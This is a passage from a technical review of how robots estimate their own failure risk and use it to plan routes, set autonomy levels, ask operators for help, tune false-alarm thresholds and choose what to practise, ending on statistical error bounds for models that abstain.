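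Suppose a corridor with glass walls takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 80, and getting stuck in the corridor adds 300 seconds on average. If the robot has a 10% chance of getting stuck, the corridor takes 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 seconds on average, so the detour is better. The detour is faster on average whenever the chance of getting stuck is above 20/300, or about 7%. If the detour were longer, the robot should accept a higher risk of getting stuck.

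The robot estimates its failure probabilities partly from its past failures on a link and partly from its camera images. A failure predictor first marks the parts of an image where the robot is likely to misjudge depth. A second model uses those parts to estimate whether the robot is about to fail at driving. The team split the work this way because driving failures are rare, and a network that learns from a few of them may only memorise where they happened. In a test, a network that received whole images predicted failures about as well as the two-step method in a familiar environment, but much worse in a new one.

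The planner keeps its estimate for each link as log odds, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of failure. If a new camera reading alone implies a failure probability of $r_t$, the update is

$$\ell_t = \ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} + \ell_{t-1} - \ell_0,$$

where $\ell_0$ is the log odds before any evidence. With a prior of 5%, $\ell_0$ is −2.94. A reading of 70% has log odds of 0.85. After one such reading the estimate is 0.85 − 2.94 + 2.94 = 0.85, or 70%. After a second it is 0.85 + 0.85 + 2.94 = 4.64, or 99%.

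The jump to 99% is correct if the two readings are independent. The 70% figure already reflects the low prior, so the first reading raised the odds of failure from 1 in 19 to 7 in 3, a factor of 44. A second independent reading multiplies the odds by 44 again.

But two images of the same shiny floor under the same lamps are not independent. If a reflection caused a wrong prediction the first time, it will probably do so again, so the second image adds almost no information and the estimate should stay close to 70%. The formula also treats failure on a link as a fixed fact that the robot gradually discovers, so repeated readings push the estimate towards 0 or 100%. If the robot fails on three in ten trips over a link, the estimate should stay at 30%.

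Overstating the risk often does no harm. In the corridor example, the robot takes the detour whether the estimate is 70% or 99%. Overstatement matters more when every route is risky, because the robot may avoid a link whose 70% risk is overstated as 99% and take one with a true risk of 80%. The error can also last, because the robot uses a camera reading to update the map only when the reading predicts some kind of failure. Clear images alone therefore don't lower an estimate raised by a false alarm, and a planner that avoids the link won't collect other evidence about it.

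The team compared this planner with one that only counts past failures on each link.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with camera evidence | Completed by counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Simulated streets | 100 | 97% | 83% |

A planner that counts failures has to fail in a place before it learns to avoid it. On the building floor, it avoided five of nine possible catastrophic failures, while the planner with camera evidence avoided all nine. A difference of four tasks out of 20 could be luck, but the simulation makes that unlikely, because the camera-based planner left 3 tasks unfinished there and the counting planner left 17. The robot also lost little time by avoiding failures. In the maze, on tasks that both planners completed, the camera-based planner took 4% longer on average than a planner that knew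 the true failure rates. The counting planner took 22% longer, mostly because it got stuck and had to replan.

The advantage of camera evidence should shrink with time, because a robot that crosses the same floor every day for a year will have good failure counts for every link, including failures that leave no sign in an image. Camera evidence is most valuable in the first weeks in a new building, if the hazards look familiar. In simulation, the predictor recognised more than 70% of failures of each kind, and most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from those in its training data.

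### How much autonomy to use

In route planning, a person's help is one of the costs of failure. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, let a robot plan how much help to use at each step. Their robot has four levels of autonomy:

- Level 0: a person performs the action.
- Level 1: the robot asks for approval before it acts.
- Level 2: the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
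- Level 3: the robot acts with no one involved.

The planner chooses an action and a level together, taking into account how much of the person's time each choice would use. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to come and open a door, and a request for approval takes 2 minutes of their time. The person approves with probability $q$, in which case the robot opens the door itself. Otherwise the person has to come anyway. Asking therefore takes $2 + 10(1-q)$ minutes on average, which is less than 10 when $q$ is above 20%. The robot estimates $q$ from earlier approvals and refusals at similar doors. At level 2, it learns in the same way how often the person overrides it.

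For each situation, the robot has a list of levels it may use. It sometimes tries a neighbouring level to see whether its cost is lower, favouring those with lower expected costs. If the level isn't on the list, the robot must first get a person's permission to add it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration, which is meant to stop the robot from experimenting with dangerous actions on its own.

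They recommend starting with a short list wherever failure would have serious consequences. One of their examples is a car that has to drive into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before it pulls out, the car may either hand over control or ask for approval. Once it is in the oncoming lane, stopping to wait for an answer is dangerous, so the car may either hand over control or drive under supervision.

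### What the convergence result covers

The paper proves that such a robot will eventually use the best level of autonomy in every situation, whatever it first assumed about the person's responses. "Best" means the lowest expected cost, given how the person really responds. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The robot keeps encountering every situation and trying every action in it.
- The person gives nearly the same answer to the same request, and the probabilities behind the answers don't change.
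- The robot's estimates of those probabilities converge.
- The person is willing to allow every level on some path from the starting level to the best one.

With enough feedback, the robot's estimates approach the person's real behaviour, so it can work out the optimal level. Exploration always leaves some chance of moving to a neighbouring level, so the robot eventually reaches the optimal one. This last assumption can fail, for example when a supervisor would let the robot work alone but has no time to watch it, which blocks the step from level 1 to level 3.

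People also change their answers as they get to know a robot. Basich and colleagues argue that the answers will settle as long as the robot's abilities stay the same, and that early mistakes will then stop mattering. They suggest a training period for the supervisor. But each software update that changes the robot's abilities starts the process again.

A more serious limit is that the best level of autonomy may be a poor one. Basich and colleagues define competence as this best level, which depends on both the robot and its supervisor. By this definition, a nervous supervisor lowers the robot's competence without changing its chance of success, and an overly trusting one raises it. The robot converges on what the person will accept, and the proof of this holds even if the person is wrong.

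The robot may also be unable to see what the person is reacting to. Suppose it can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell the two kinds apart. A supervisor who approves only the push doors will seem to answer at random, and the robot will stay cautious at every door. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), by the same team, presents a method for this problem. When answers look inconsistent, the robot searches the sensor data its planner hasn't been using for a feature that would explain them. It might find that a person who approves half of all door requests approves every light door and no heavy ones. In simulated deliveries, the method found the features behind the person's decisions and made the robot operate more efficiently. The method can't find a feature that the robot's sensors don't record.

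The model receives approvals and refusals only at level 1, and overrides only at level 2. If the gripper wears out after the robot has started working alone at level 3, the model gets no feedback that would send it back to a lower level. An operator could provide that feedback by supervising a sample of level 3 actions, though this would take some time.

### Few interventions, and little evidence of safety

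The main experiment simulated a robot delivering packages on a campus. The robot had to go through doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. It also had to cross roads where visibility affected the supervisor's answers but was missing from the robot's model. When the robot repeated one delivery, its use of the four levels changed as follows.

| Share of actions | First delivery | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
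|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done by a person (level 0) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| After approval (level 1) | 45.8% | 12.5% | none | none |
| Under supervision (level 2) | none | 50.0% | none | none |
| Alone (level 3) | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By delivery 150, after about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot used the best level in nearly all the situations it could still encounter. Across the whole campus, the figure stayed at about 90% because the robot had stopped visiting most of it. With random deliveries, the robot reached nearly 100% everywhere, but needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses. The proof's first assumption matters in practice because a robot that has settled into a routine stops learning about everything outside it.

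The car needed fewer than 60 responses to reach almost 90%, and it eventually passed the obstacle without any supervision. Basich and colleagues present the small number as an advantage. It does reduce the person's workload, but it is weak evidence of safety. Even 60 favourable responses about the same manoeuvre would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a person objecting to as many as 5% of the car's attempts, which is far too many for driving towards oncoming traffic. Basich and colleagues ran these tests in simulation and left tests with real people to future work.

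### Whether self-assessment helps an operator

A supervisor who doesn't know how good a robot is may watch it too closely or not closely enough. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether the robot's report of its own proficiency helps. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Hitting a hidden crater ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort.

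Each task was worth 5 points. A failure lost all 5, an abort lost 3, and each move by hand lost 0.1. Aborting therefore left 2 points, so letting the robot drive was better if it had more than a 40% chance of success.

Before some of the tasks, the robot reported one of five levels of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". The report came from 100 simulated runs of the task for some participants and was chosen at random for others. Participants had significantly fewer failures with reports based on simulations than with no reports. The paper gives the effect size (Cramér's V, on a scale from 0 to 1) as 0.22, but its test statistic implies about 0.15, which is small. Aborts were more common when the robot gave a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably abandoned tasks rather than successes.

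Participants did more of the driving themselves when the robot reported low confidence. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate, so inaccurate reports can lead operators to make bad decisions. Telling people about a robot's confidence helps only after someone has checked that it matches how well the robot performs.

Self-reported trust rose slightly with informed reports, but the increase could have been due to chance. Trust depended far more on how well the robot drove. *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (2022), another online study by the same researchers, found that reports improved performance and choices of autonomy level, and that they did increase trust. An operator who receives a warning should trust the robot less on that task, so more trust is not always a good result.

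Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied what people without robotics experience want to know before a robot tries something new in their home. They recruited 14 people in person and 112 online, who saw up to four kinds of information about each task: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts from its record on a similar task. Each kind made people feel better informed, and success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures.

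The descriptions help people prepare for specific failures, which a percentage can't do. If a robot warns that it might drop a vase, its owner can stand ready to catch it. Participants wanted both the robot's estimate for the new task and its real record on similar ones. The study shows how people would use accurate estimates, but not that robots can supply them, because the "estimates" were success rates from published tests of the same tasks.

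### When a robot should ask for help

A warning also takes up the operator's time, and the operator may not be able to help. The rule for handing over a case depends on the helper's chance of success as well as the system's own. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that predicts how well it can manage alone and how much a person's intervention would help. The robot sent most of its alerts when it could do little alone, and in those situations it sent more when it predicted that help would be useful. In a study with a physical robot, this policy, learned entirely in simulation, reduced alerts and the operators' workload while task performance improved.

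A robot can't rely on operators to judge whether they are able to help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, slightly above the experts' 6.8, while people with intermediate experience gave only 4.2. In some scenarios the robot explored better alone than with a novice intervening. The confidence ratings came from just 19 people, so the exact averages matter less than the general risk. A robot that hands over control whenever its confidence is low may hand it to someone who is more confident but worse at the task.

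Setting the threshold at which a robot asks for help is also hard. *REALM* (2025) reports trouble finding a setting that made a robot ask for help at one junction in a task without also asking when it needed none. Some methods choose the threshold to meet a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee depends on new situations resembling those used to choose the threshold.

That resemblance can disappear when a robot moves from simulation to hardware. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a guidewire through blood vessels towards the brain. In simulation, its failure predictors caught at least 99.3% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps in advance. On a physical model of the vessels, the predicted risk still rose before failures, but it often passed the 50% warning level during successful runs too. The system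 can pull the wire back when the risk stays high. These false alarms could make it withdraw a wire that was about to reach its target, and nobody has shown that withdrawal is safe.

An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested an AI model, Astra, as the supervisor of a robot policy from Xiaomi. With Astra's help, the policy completed 11 of 29 scenes in which it had previously made a wrong decision, and 24 of 50 in which it had made the right decision but carried it out badly. It also failed 11 scenes that it had completed alone, and Astra had intervened in all of them. In three, Astra tried to correct a grasp and missed, and its takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so Astra couldn't try again. In another, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. The supervision rescued many more scenes than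 it spoiled, but testing only the scenes that had originally failed would not have revealed these losses.

### Replaying the moment of an alarm

An ordinary test can't show what would have happened if a robot had responded differently to an alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) investigate this by saving the complete state of the simulator and the robot's policy every 8 or 10 steps, then trying different responses from each saved point.

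Responses include carrying on and a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, sometimes lowers and opens its gripper, and backs away before the policy resumes. The team ran each response at least four times from a saved moment, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements. They counted the moment as recoverable if, by a deliberately cautious estimate, any response had at least a 50% chance of completing the task in the time left. They ran 128,340 restarts in total.

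The policy OpenVLA-OFT failed on 66 of 481 varied tasks. Only 14 of those failures had a saved moment from which carrying on would probably have worked. Allowing a scripted recovery as well raised the number to 34. The other 32 had no recoverable moment, so neither response would have prevented them, even with an earlier alarm.

The same script did not help every robot. With the policy $\pi_{0.5}$, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable by carrying on, and the same number were recoverable with the script. With a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the team had weakened with heavy random disturbances, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by carrying on, but only 41 with the script. Whether a robot can still recover therefore depends on the responses available to it, and improving the recovery script can make an existing alarm more useful without any change to the detector.

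Alarms could also come too late for the script to rescue the robot. When the script could have recovered from a failure of OpenVLA-OFT, its last chance to do so typically came at step 64 of 220. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the robot's hand has barely moved for a while, raised it at step 133 on average in failed runs.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

If recovery isn't possible, an alarm can still save time by stopping a failing attempt early. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. They measure all losses, including time, in resets, where one reset means clearing up and putting everything back for a new attempt. The time taken by a typical successful run counts as 0.1 resets.

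A failed run ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. A false alarm costs much more, because it turns a success into a reset and another attempt. Stopping on alarms is worthwhile if the share of successful runs with a false alarm is below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + c\,(t_{\text{fa}} - T_s) + C}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures that the detector catches, and $c$ is the cost of one step. Failing runs last $T_f$ steps if nobody stops them, and the detector catches them at step $t_d$. False alarms come at step $t_{\text{fa}}$ in runs that would have succeeded at step $T_s$. $C$ is the expected cost of completing a task, including any retries, when the robot never stops early.

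A correct alarm saves the most when it comes at the first step of a failed run. OpenVLA-OFT's failures all lasted the full 220 steps, equivalent to 0.227 resets, so one correct alarm can save at most that much. A false alarm just before the end of a successful run adds a reset and a new attempt, equivalent to 1 + 0.297 = 1.297 resets. One such false alarm therefore cancels the savings from almost six correct alarms at the first step.

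Out of 1,000 runs, about 137 fail and 863 succeed. The ideal detector saves 137 × 0.227 ≈ 31 resets, a saving that 24 false alarms, or 2.8% of the successful runs, would cancel out. Earlier false alarms waste less time, so it takes slightly more of them to cancel the saving. Depending on when false alarms occur, the break-even rate is 2.8 to 3.3% of successful runs for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% for $\pi_{0.5}$, which fails less often.

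| | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| False alarms an ideal detector can afford | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
| False alarms the movement monitor can afford | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| False alarms the movement monitor raised | 7.25% | 7.04% |

The movement monitor has to give fewer false alarms to be useful, because it misses some failures and catches the rest late. The team set its threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, a common target, and the rate on new runs was even higher. Acting on its alarms added 0.084 resets per completed OpenVLA-OFT task, an increase of 28%. Stopping every run at step 168, whatever the robot was doing, added only 0.004, too little to distinguish from zero.

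Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 reliably lowered costs compared with never stopping. Part of the reason is that every failure was a timeout, so counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly (AUROC of 1).

The limit of 2.0 to 3.3% on false alarms in successful runs applies to this cost model and shouldn't be used for other robots. If a successful OpenVLA-OFT run took half as long as a reset instead of a tenth, the same formula would give a limit of almost 10% for the ideal detector. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and an immediate stop prevented that damage, the limit would be about 13%. The simulated arm's failures are timeouts, which break nothing and are about the least harmful failures a robot can have. The balance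 would be very different for a surgical robot or a car.

Alarms are also more worthwhile when a policy fails often. On a weakened policy that failed in 34% of its runs, a detector built like SAFE lowered the cost in some tests. Using alarms to trigger the scripted recovery instead of a reset also cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of its earlier level. Even then, no monitor clearly beat leaving the robot alone on the two strong policies.

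## Choosing what to practise

A robot that tracks where it tends to fail can also use its idle time to improve. Practice is slow on real hardware, so the choice of skill matters. The obvious rule of practising the weakest skill often fails.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to put a ball on a slanted table. The ball rolls off whenever the robot sets it down directly, so placing it directly is the robot's weakest skill, and practice won't improve it. The robot can succeed only by placing a ring on a rough part of the table and then putting the ball inside the ring. A robot may also be weak at a skill that its tasks never require.

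The rule makes sense in some conditions. Son and Sethi (2006), in *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning*, worked out how a learner should divide study time. If each extra hour brings a smaller gain than the last, weaker items should get more time. If learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, the best division depends on the total time available, in ways that are hard to guess. A robot that has to fail many times before its first success learns in the second way.

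### Estimate, extrapolate, situate

Kumar and colleagues' robot starts with a fixed set of skills, such as picking, placing and sweeping. Each skill has settings, such as where to grip an object or how fast to sweep, and the robot learns to choose better ones through practice. A planner looks for the chain of skills with the highest product of success rates, $c_0 \times \dots \times c_n$, which is the probability that the whole plan works if the skills succeed independently. The robot chooses what to practise using a three-step method called Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate.

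The robot estimates its current success rate at each skill from its attempts so far. It updates its settings only occasionally and may try a skill just a few times between updates, so the estimate also needs a starting assumption. Kumar and colleagues chose an optimistic one, with an average success rate of about 91%. Before the first update, the robot would have to fail at a skill ten times in a row to bring the estimate below 50%.

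The robot then extrapolates, which means predicting the success rate after more practice. The team tried fitting a learning curve to each skill, but a cruder rule worked at least as well. It assumes that the best recent improvement will happen again:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{next}} = \min\Big(1,\; \hat{c}_m + \max_{m-2 \,\le\, i,j \,<\, m} (\hat{c}_j - \hat{c}_i)\Big).$$

Here $\hat{c}_m$ is the present estimate, and $i$ and $j$ are the two periods before it. If a skill's success rate has stayed at zero, the predicted gain is zero, so the robot stops practising it.

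For each skill, the robot plans its ten most recent tasks again as if practice had already improved that skill, and averages the success probabilities of the best plans. It then practises the skill with the highest average.

Suppose a robot tidies a playroom. In 80% of its tasks it has to grasp a brush and sweep toys into a bin. In the other 20% it has to grasp a cushion and throw it onto a high shelf. With the success rates below, it completes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 37.8% of its tasks.

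| Skill practised | Success rate now | Predicted after practice | Tasks completed after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 90% | 95% | 39.9% |
| Sweeping | 50% | 60% | 45.0% |
| Throwing | 10% | 30% | 41.4% |

Practising sweeping does twice as much good as practising throwing because sweeping tasks are more common, even though throwing is the weakest skill and would improve the most. If the two kinds of task were equally common, throwing would be the better choice.

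### What the robots learned

Kumar and colleagues compared their method (Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate) with seven others in three simulated environments, with ten runs each. Four of the alternatives also chose a skill to practise, but picked the weakest, the one with the largest predicted gain, the least practised, or a random one that had appeared in a plan. The other three repeated whole tasks, took random available actions, or used reinforcement learning without a planner. In all three environments, Kumar and colleagues' method needed the fewest actions to reach a given success rate.

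Practising the weakest skill failed, as expected, when that skill could not improve. In one environment, the robot had to cross a row of 25 rooms to reach a light switch, and it kept practising a "jump" to the last room that could never work. The rule also did badly in a simulated playroom where every skill could improve, because it spent time on skills that mattered little. Choosing the skill with the largest predicted gain did about as badly.

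The team also ran their method on a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, with five independent runs and three test tasks per run at each measurement. In the ball task, success rose from 0 of 15 tests to 3 after 120 actions and 12 after 240. In a playroom where the robot swept two toys into a bin, it rose from 8 of 15 to 14 after 120 actions and stayed there. Each run took one to three hours. Many of the actions only moved the robot into position, since practising one sweep could take up to 19 skills in a row. The team did not run any of the alternative methods on the real robot, so the evidence that the choice of skill caused the improvement comes from simulation.

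Another test changed the task but kept the skills the same. When the simulated robot had to put both toys in the bin, it practised sweeping 110 times on average and never practised dropping a toy in by hand. When it had to put away only one toy, it practised dropping 306 times and never practised sweeping. It still practised picking up the brush 88 times, even though dropping a toy by hand doesn't require the brush.

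The simulated playroom robot also needed more than good choices about what to practise. Its designers had picked out the features relevant to each skill and let similar skills share part of their learned network. Without either of these aids, the robot made no meaningful progress in 2,000 actions.

### Planning a whole practice budget

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is short-sighted because it considers only the next round of practice. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three skills that each work 10% of the time and improve by 10 percentage points with each round of practice. Skill 1 alone earns a reward of 1. Skills 2 and 3, used one after the other, earn a reward of 4.

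The best plan at the start is to use skill 1, for an expected reward of 0.1. One round of practice on skill 1 raises this to 0.2. One round on skill 2 or 3 makes the longer plan worth only 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 already available from skill 1. A greedy robot therefore practises skill 1 until it always works, which takes nine rounds and earns a reward of 1. After that, no single round on any skill would increase the reward, so the robot never practises the others. With 20 rounds available, it could have perfected skills 2 and 3 in 18 rounds and earned a reward of 4.

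The greedy choice is correct if time is short. With six rounds, practising skill 1 gives an expected reward of 0.7, while splitting the rounds between the other two gives 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The two strategies tie at seven rounds, and splitting is better from eight onwards. A robot therefore has to take into account how much practice it will get.

Deliberate Practice plans for the whole budget $B$ at once. If $b_u$ is the number of rounds for skill $u$, $p_u$ its present success rate and $\Delta_u$ its improvement per round, the robot solves

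$$\max_b\; V(\hat{p}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_u b_u \le B, \qquad \hat{p}_u = \min(1,\; p_u + \Delta_u b_u),$$

where $V(\hat{p})$ is the expected reward of the best plan with the improved skills. This is hard because every way of dividing the budget has its own best plan. But the division and the plan both serve to maximise the same reward, so Vats and colleagues could merge them into one problem that standard software solves exactly. The largest one, with 22 skills and about 5,000 situations, took at most six minutes.

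Deliberate Practice was tested on a simulated arm that puts an object into one of three drawers. The top drawer is the easiest and earns a reward of 1, the middle one earns 2 and the bottom one earns 4. With 100 practice episodes, Deliberate Practice learned to use the top drawer, with 150 the middle one, and with 250 the bottom one. The four alternatives (including Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate) stayed with the easiest plan at every practice budget. They did about as well as Deliberate Practice at 100 episodes and much worse at 150 and 250. Deliberate Practice also adjusted to the budget on a real robot arm, which learned to start a toaster (reward 1) with 30 episodes and to open and close a microwave to make oatmeal (reward 2) with 60.

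In a harder version with four objects and plans of up to ten skills, even random practice beat Estimate, Extrapolate, Situate. No single round of practice improved any plan, so the greedy method had no basis for choosing a skill. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the greedy method used Deliberate Practice's learning curves instead of Kumar and colleagues' optimistic predictions, and those predictions might have led the robot to try more skills.

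### Following the fastest progress

An older approach needs no list of tasks. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, gave a robot a drive towards situations in which it makes the most learning progress. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, extended this to a robot that generates its own goals and chooses among them by measures such as how fast its competence is rising. This rule steers a robot away from tasks it has mastered and tasks it can't learn, since it makes no progress on either. In the playroom example, the robot would practise throwing, because the rule doesn't take into account how often it needs to throw. That is a flaw if the robot's tasks are known, but reasonable for a robot whose future tasks are unknown.

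*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives three conditions that together make the fastest-progress rule optimal. All tasks must matter equally, practising one must not change performance on the others, and it must not change how much the learner can gain from later practice. The learner also has to know its future progress, but it usually has only its past progress to go by.

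Measuring even past progress is difficult when there are thousands of goals. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues used a language model's self-assessment to select training data. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had a language-model agent estimate its progress on each goal as it learned. The agent, a small model with 248 million parameters, played a text game about picking up objects, growing plants and feeding animals. Of its 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible with the objects available. Only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal, so an agent that picked goals at random would try one about once in a thousand episodes.

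MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of a goal. It also keeps older versions of this predictor. The estimated progress on goal $g$ is the difference between the new and old predictions,

$$\left| C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{past}}(g) \right|,$$

and the agent picks goals in proportion to it, with some random choices. The absolute value means that a fall from 70% to 50% counts as much as a rise, so the agent returns to goals it is forgetting. Because similar goals have similar descriptions, success at growing one animal also changes the prediction for others.

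Over 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached 90% success on every kind of goal. On goals it had never practised, its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. That method had no error on carnivores, but only because it predicted failure and its agents never learned to grow them.

A method that received expert-made groups of goals learned even faster. One group held all the impossible goals, so the agent could dismiss them together. MAGELLAN does not need anyone to make the groups. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their results to real-world learning because they used a small model and a controlled game.

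### Bad predictions and linked skills

All these methods depend on predicting improvement, which is hard to do reliably from a few attempts. Suppose a skill has a constant 50% chance of success and the robot tries it four times in each period. If the robot estimates the success rate as the share of attempts that succeed, its estimates for two periods will differ by 27 percentage points on average through luck alone. Kumar and colleagues' formula, as printed, treats a fall like a rise, so it would predict a gain of that size for a skill that isn't improving.

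A robot that overestimates how much practice will improve a skill tends to correct the error, because it practises the skill and sees no improvement. An underestimate can last because the robot may never practise the skill and find out, just as a robot that hands over every task it expects to do badly may never learn that it could do them. This is a good reason to start with optimistic estimates when there is plenty of time to practise.

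Overestimating how fast skills improve does more harm when the practice budget is fixed. In Vats and colleagues' example, suppose skills 2 and 3 really improve by only 3 points per round. Ten rounds on each would bring them to 40%, for an expected reward of 0.64, when the robot could have earned 1 from skill 1. Deliberate Practice updates its estimates of learning rates as it goes, but it masters the skills in the order of the plan, so it may not detect that the last one improves slowly until most of the budget is gone. Its proof of optimality holds only if the predicted learning curves are right, and Vats and colleagues name overly optimistic starting assumptions as a main limitation.

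One skill in a plan can also affect whether a later one succeeds. Suppose a robot always picks up a cup, but half the time it grips the rim and then can't put the cup down properly. It would estimate its success rate as 100% for picking and 50% for placing, so it would practise placing even though it needs a better grip. Kumar and colleagues assume that a skill's chance of success is the same from every state in which it can start, but acknowledge that a grasp can break this assumption.

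Practising one skill can also improve another. For this reason, similar skills share part of a network in Kumar and colleagues' method, but the method still predicts each skill's progress separately. Pappalardo and colleagues tried to account for how skills affect each other. Before training began, a language model predicted which of 256 goals in the video game Craftax would help with which others, and which skills would show that the agent was ready to practise a goal. The training program combined these predictions with running estimates of the agent's progress.

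| Target goal | Progress alone | Progress with predicted links |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

These are average success rates over five runs. Training only on the target gave 0% every time, because an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. With the predicted links, the agent practised collecting smaller amounts of wood first. The method based on progress alone was a weak baseline here because it could not tell which other goals might help with the target. When all 256 goals counted equally, the links helped less. They raised the final success rate from 25.5% to 31.3% for an agent that could use skills it had learned for other goals, and made little difference for an agent that could not.

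The benefit of practice also depends on which part of a robot's software learns from it. *RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to. The robot attempts whole tasks in this simulation, and the system records the first skill that fails. People then demonstrate the two skills responsible for the most failures. This method never selects a skill that no task needs, but it may select one that can't improve, because it doesn't predict gains. With 150 extra demonstrations on each of two real robots, success rose from 13.3% to 75.0% and from 40.0% to 83.8%. Spreading the same number of demonstrations evenly gave 30.0% and 47.5%.

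Those comparisons changed two things at once, because RoboCoach also keeps a separate set of added weights for each skill. Simulations on two sets of tasks separated the effects. When all skills shared one set of weights, targeted demonstrations raised final success by 0.8 percentage points on the first set of tasks and lowered it by 4.8 on the second, compared with evenly spread demonstrations. Success rose by 3.4 and 13.2 points when the same targeted demonstrations were used to train only the weights for the skills they showed.

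## What tests and statistical guarantees can establish

Before people rely on a system that chooses which cases to take on, someone has to test it on cases that played no part in building it. Suppose a language model abstains on some questions, answers 299 others and gets all of them right. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $b$, the chance of seeing no errors in $m$ independent cases is

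$$(1-b)^m.$$

A model with an error rate of $b = 1\%$ has just under a 5% chance of answering $m = 299$ independent test cases without an error. A model with a higher error rate is even less likely to do so, so if a model passes, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. A looser bound of 5% needs only 59 cases without an error. A single mistake raises the requirement for the 1% bound from 299 cases to 473.

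Only questions the model answers count towards these totals. If it answers 40% of questions, the tester needs to ask about 750 to collect 299 answers.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

This calculation assumes that the tester fixed the confidence threshold before the test, but developers usually want to use the test data to choose it. If they try many thresholds and keep the most permissive one that looks safe, that threshold may look safe only by chance.

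Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, deal with this by computing a cautious upper bound on the error rate for each threshold they try. If a threshold accepts $m$ cases and $e$ of them are errors, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With no errors, the left side reduces to $(1-b)^m$. They also divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds they try, to limit the chance that any of the bounds is wrong.

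For example, suppose a developer wants at most 5% of a model's answers to be wrong, sets $\delta$ at 5%, and compares three thresholds on the same 1,000 questions.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | Upper bound for one threshold | Upper bound after trying three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 6.6% | 7.1% |

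The most permissive threshold's observed error rate equals the target, but its true error rate could easily be higher. The middle threshold would qualify if it were the only candidate, but it narrowly fails once the developer corrects for testing three, so only the strictest qualifies. A larger test would bring the bounds closer to the observed rates, and the middle threshold might then qualify.

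Trying every possible threshold would make the correction much larger, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm uses binary search. It sorts the test cases by confidence and starts with a threshold that accepts about half of them. If the bound is below the target, it tries a more permissive threshold. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one. With 5,000 cases, it needs to try 13 thresholds.

They tested the method on networks that sort photographs into categories, with $\delta$ set to 0.1%. At that setting and with 13 tries, establishing a 1% bound on the error rate would require 943 accepted images with no errors. The table shows the results on new images. In the "top five" test, an answer counts as right if the correct category is among the network's five best guesses.

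| Image collection | Guaranteed error rate | Images classified | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
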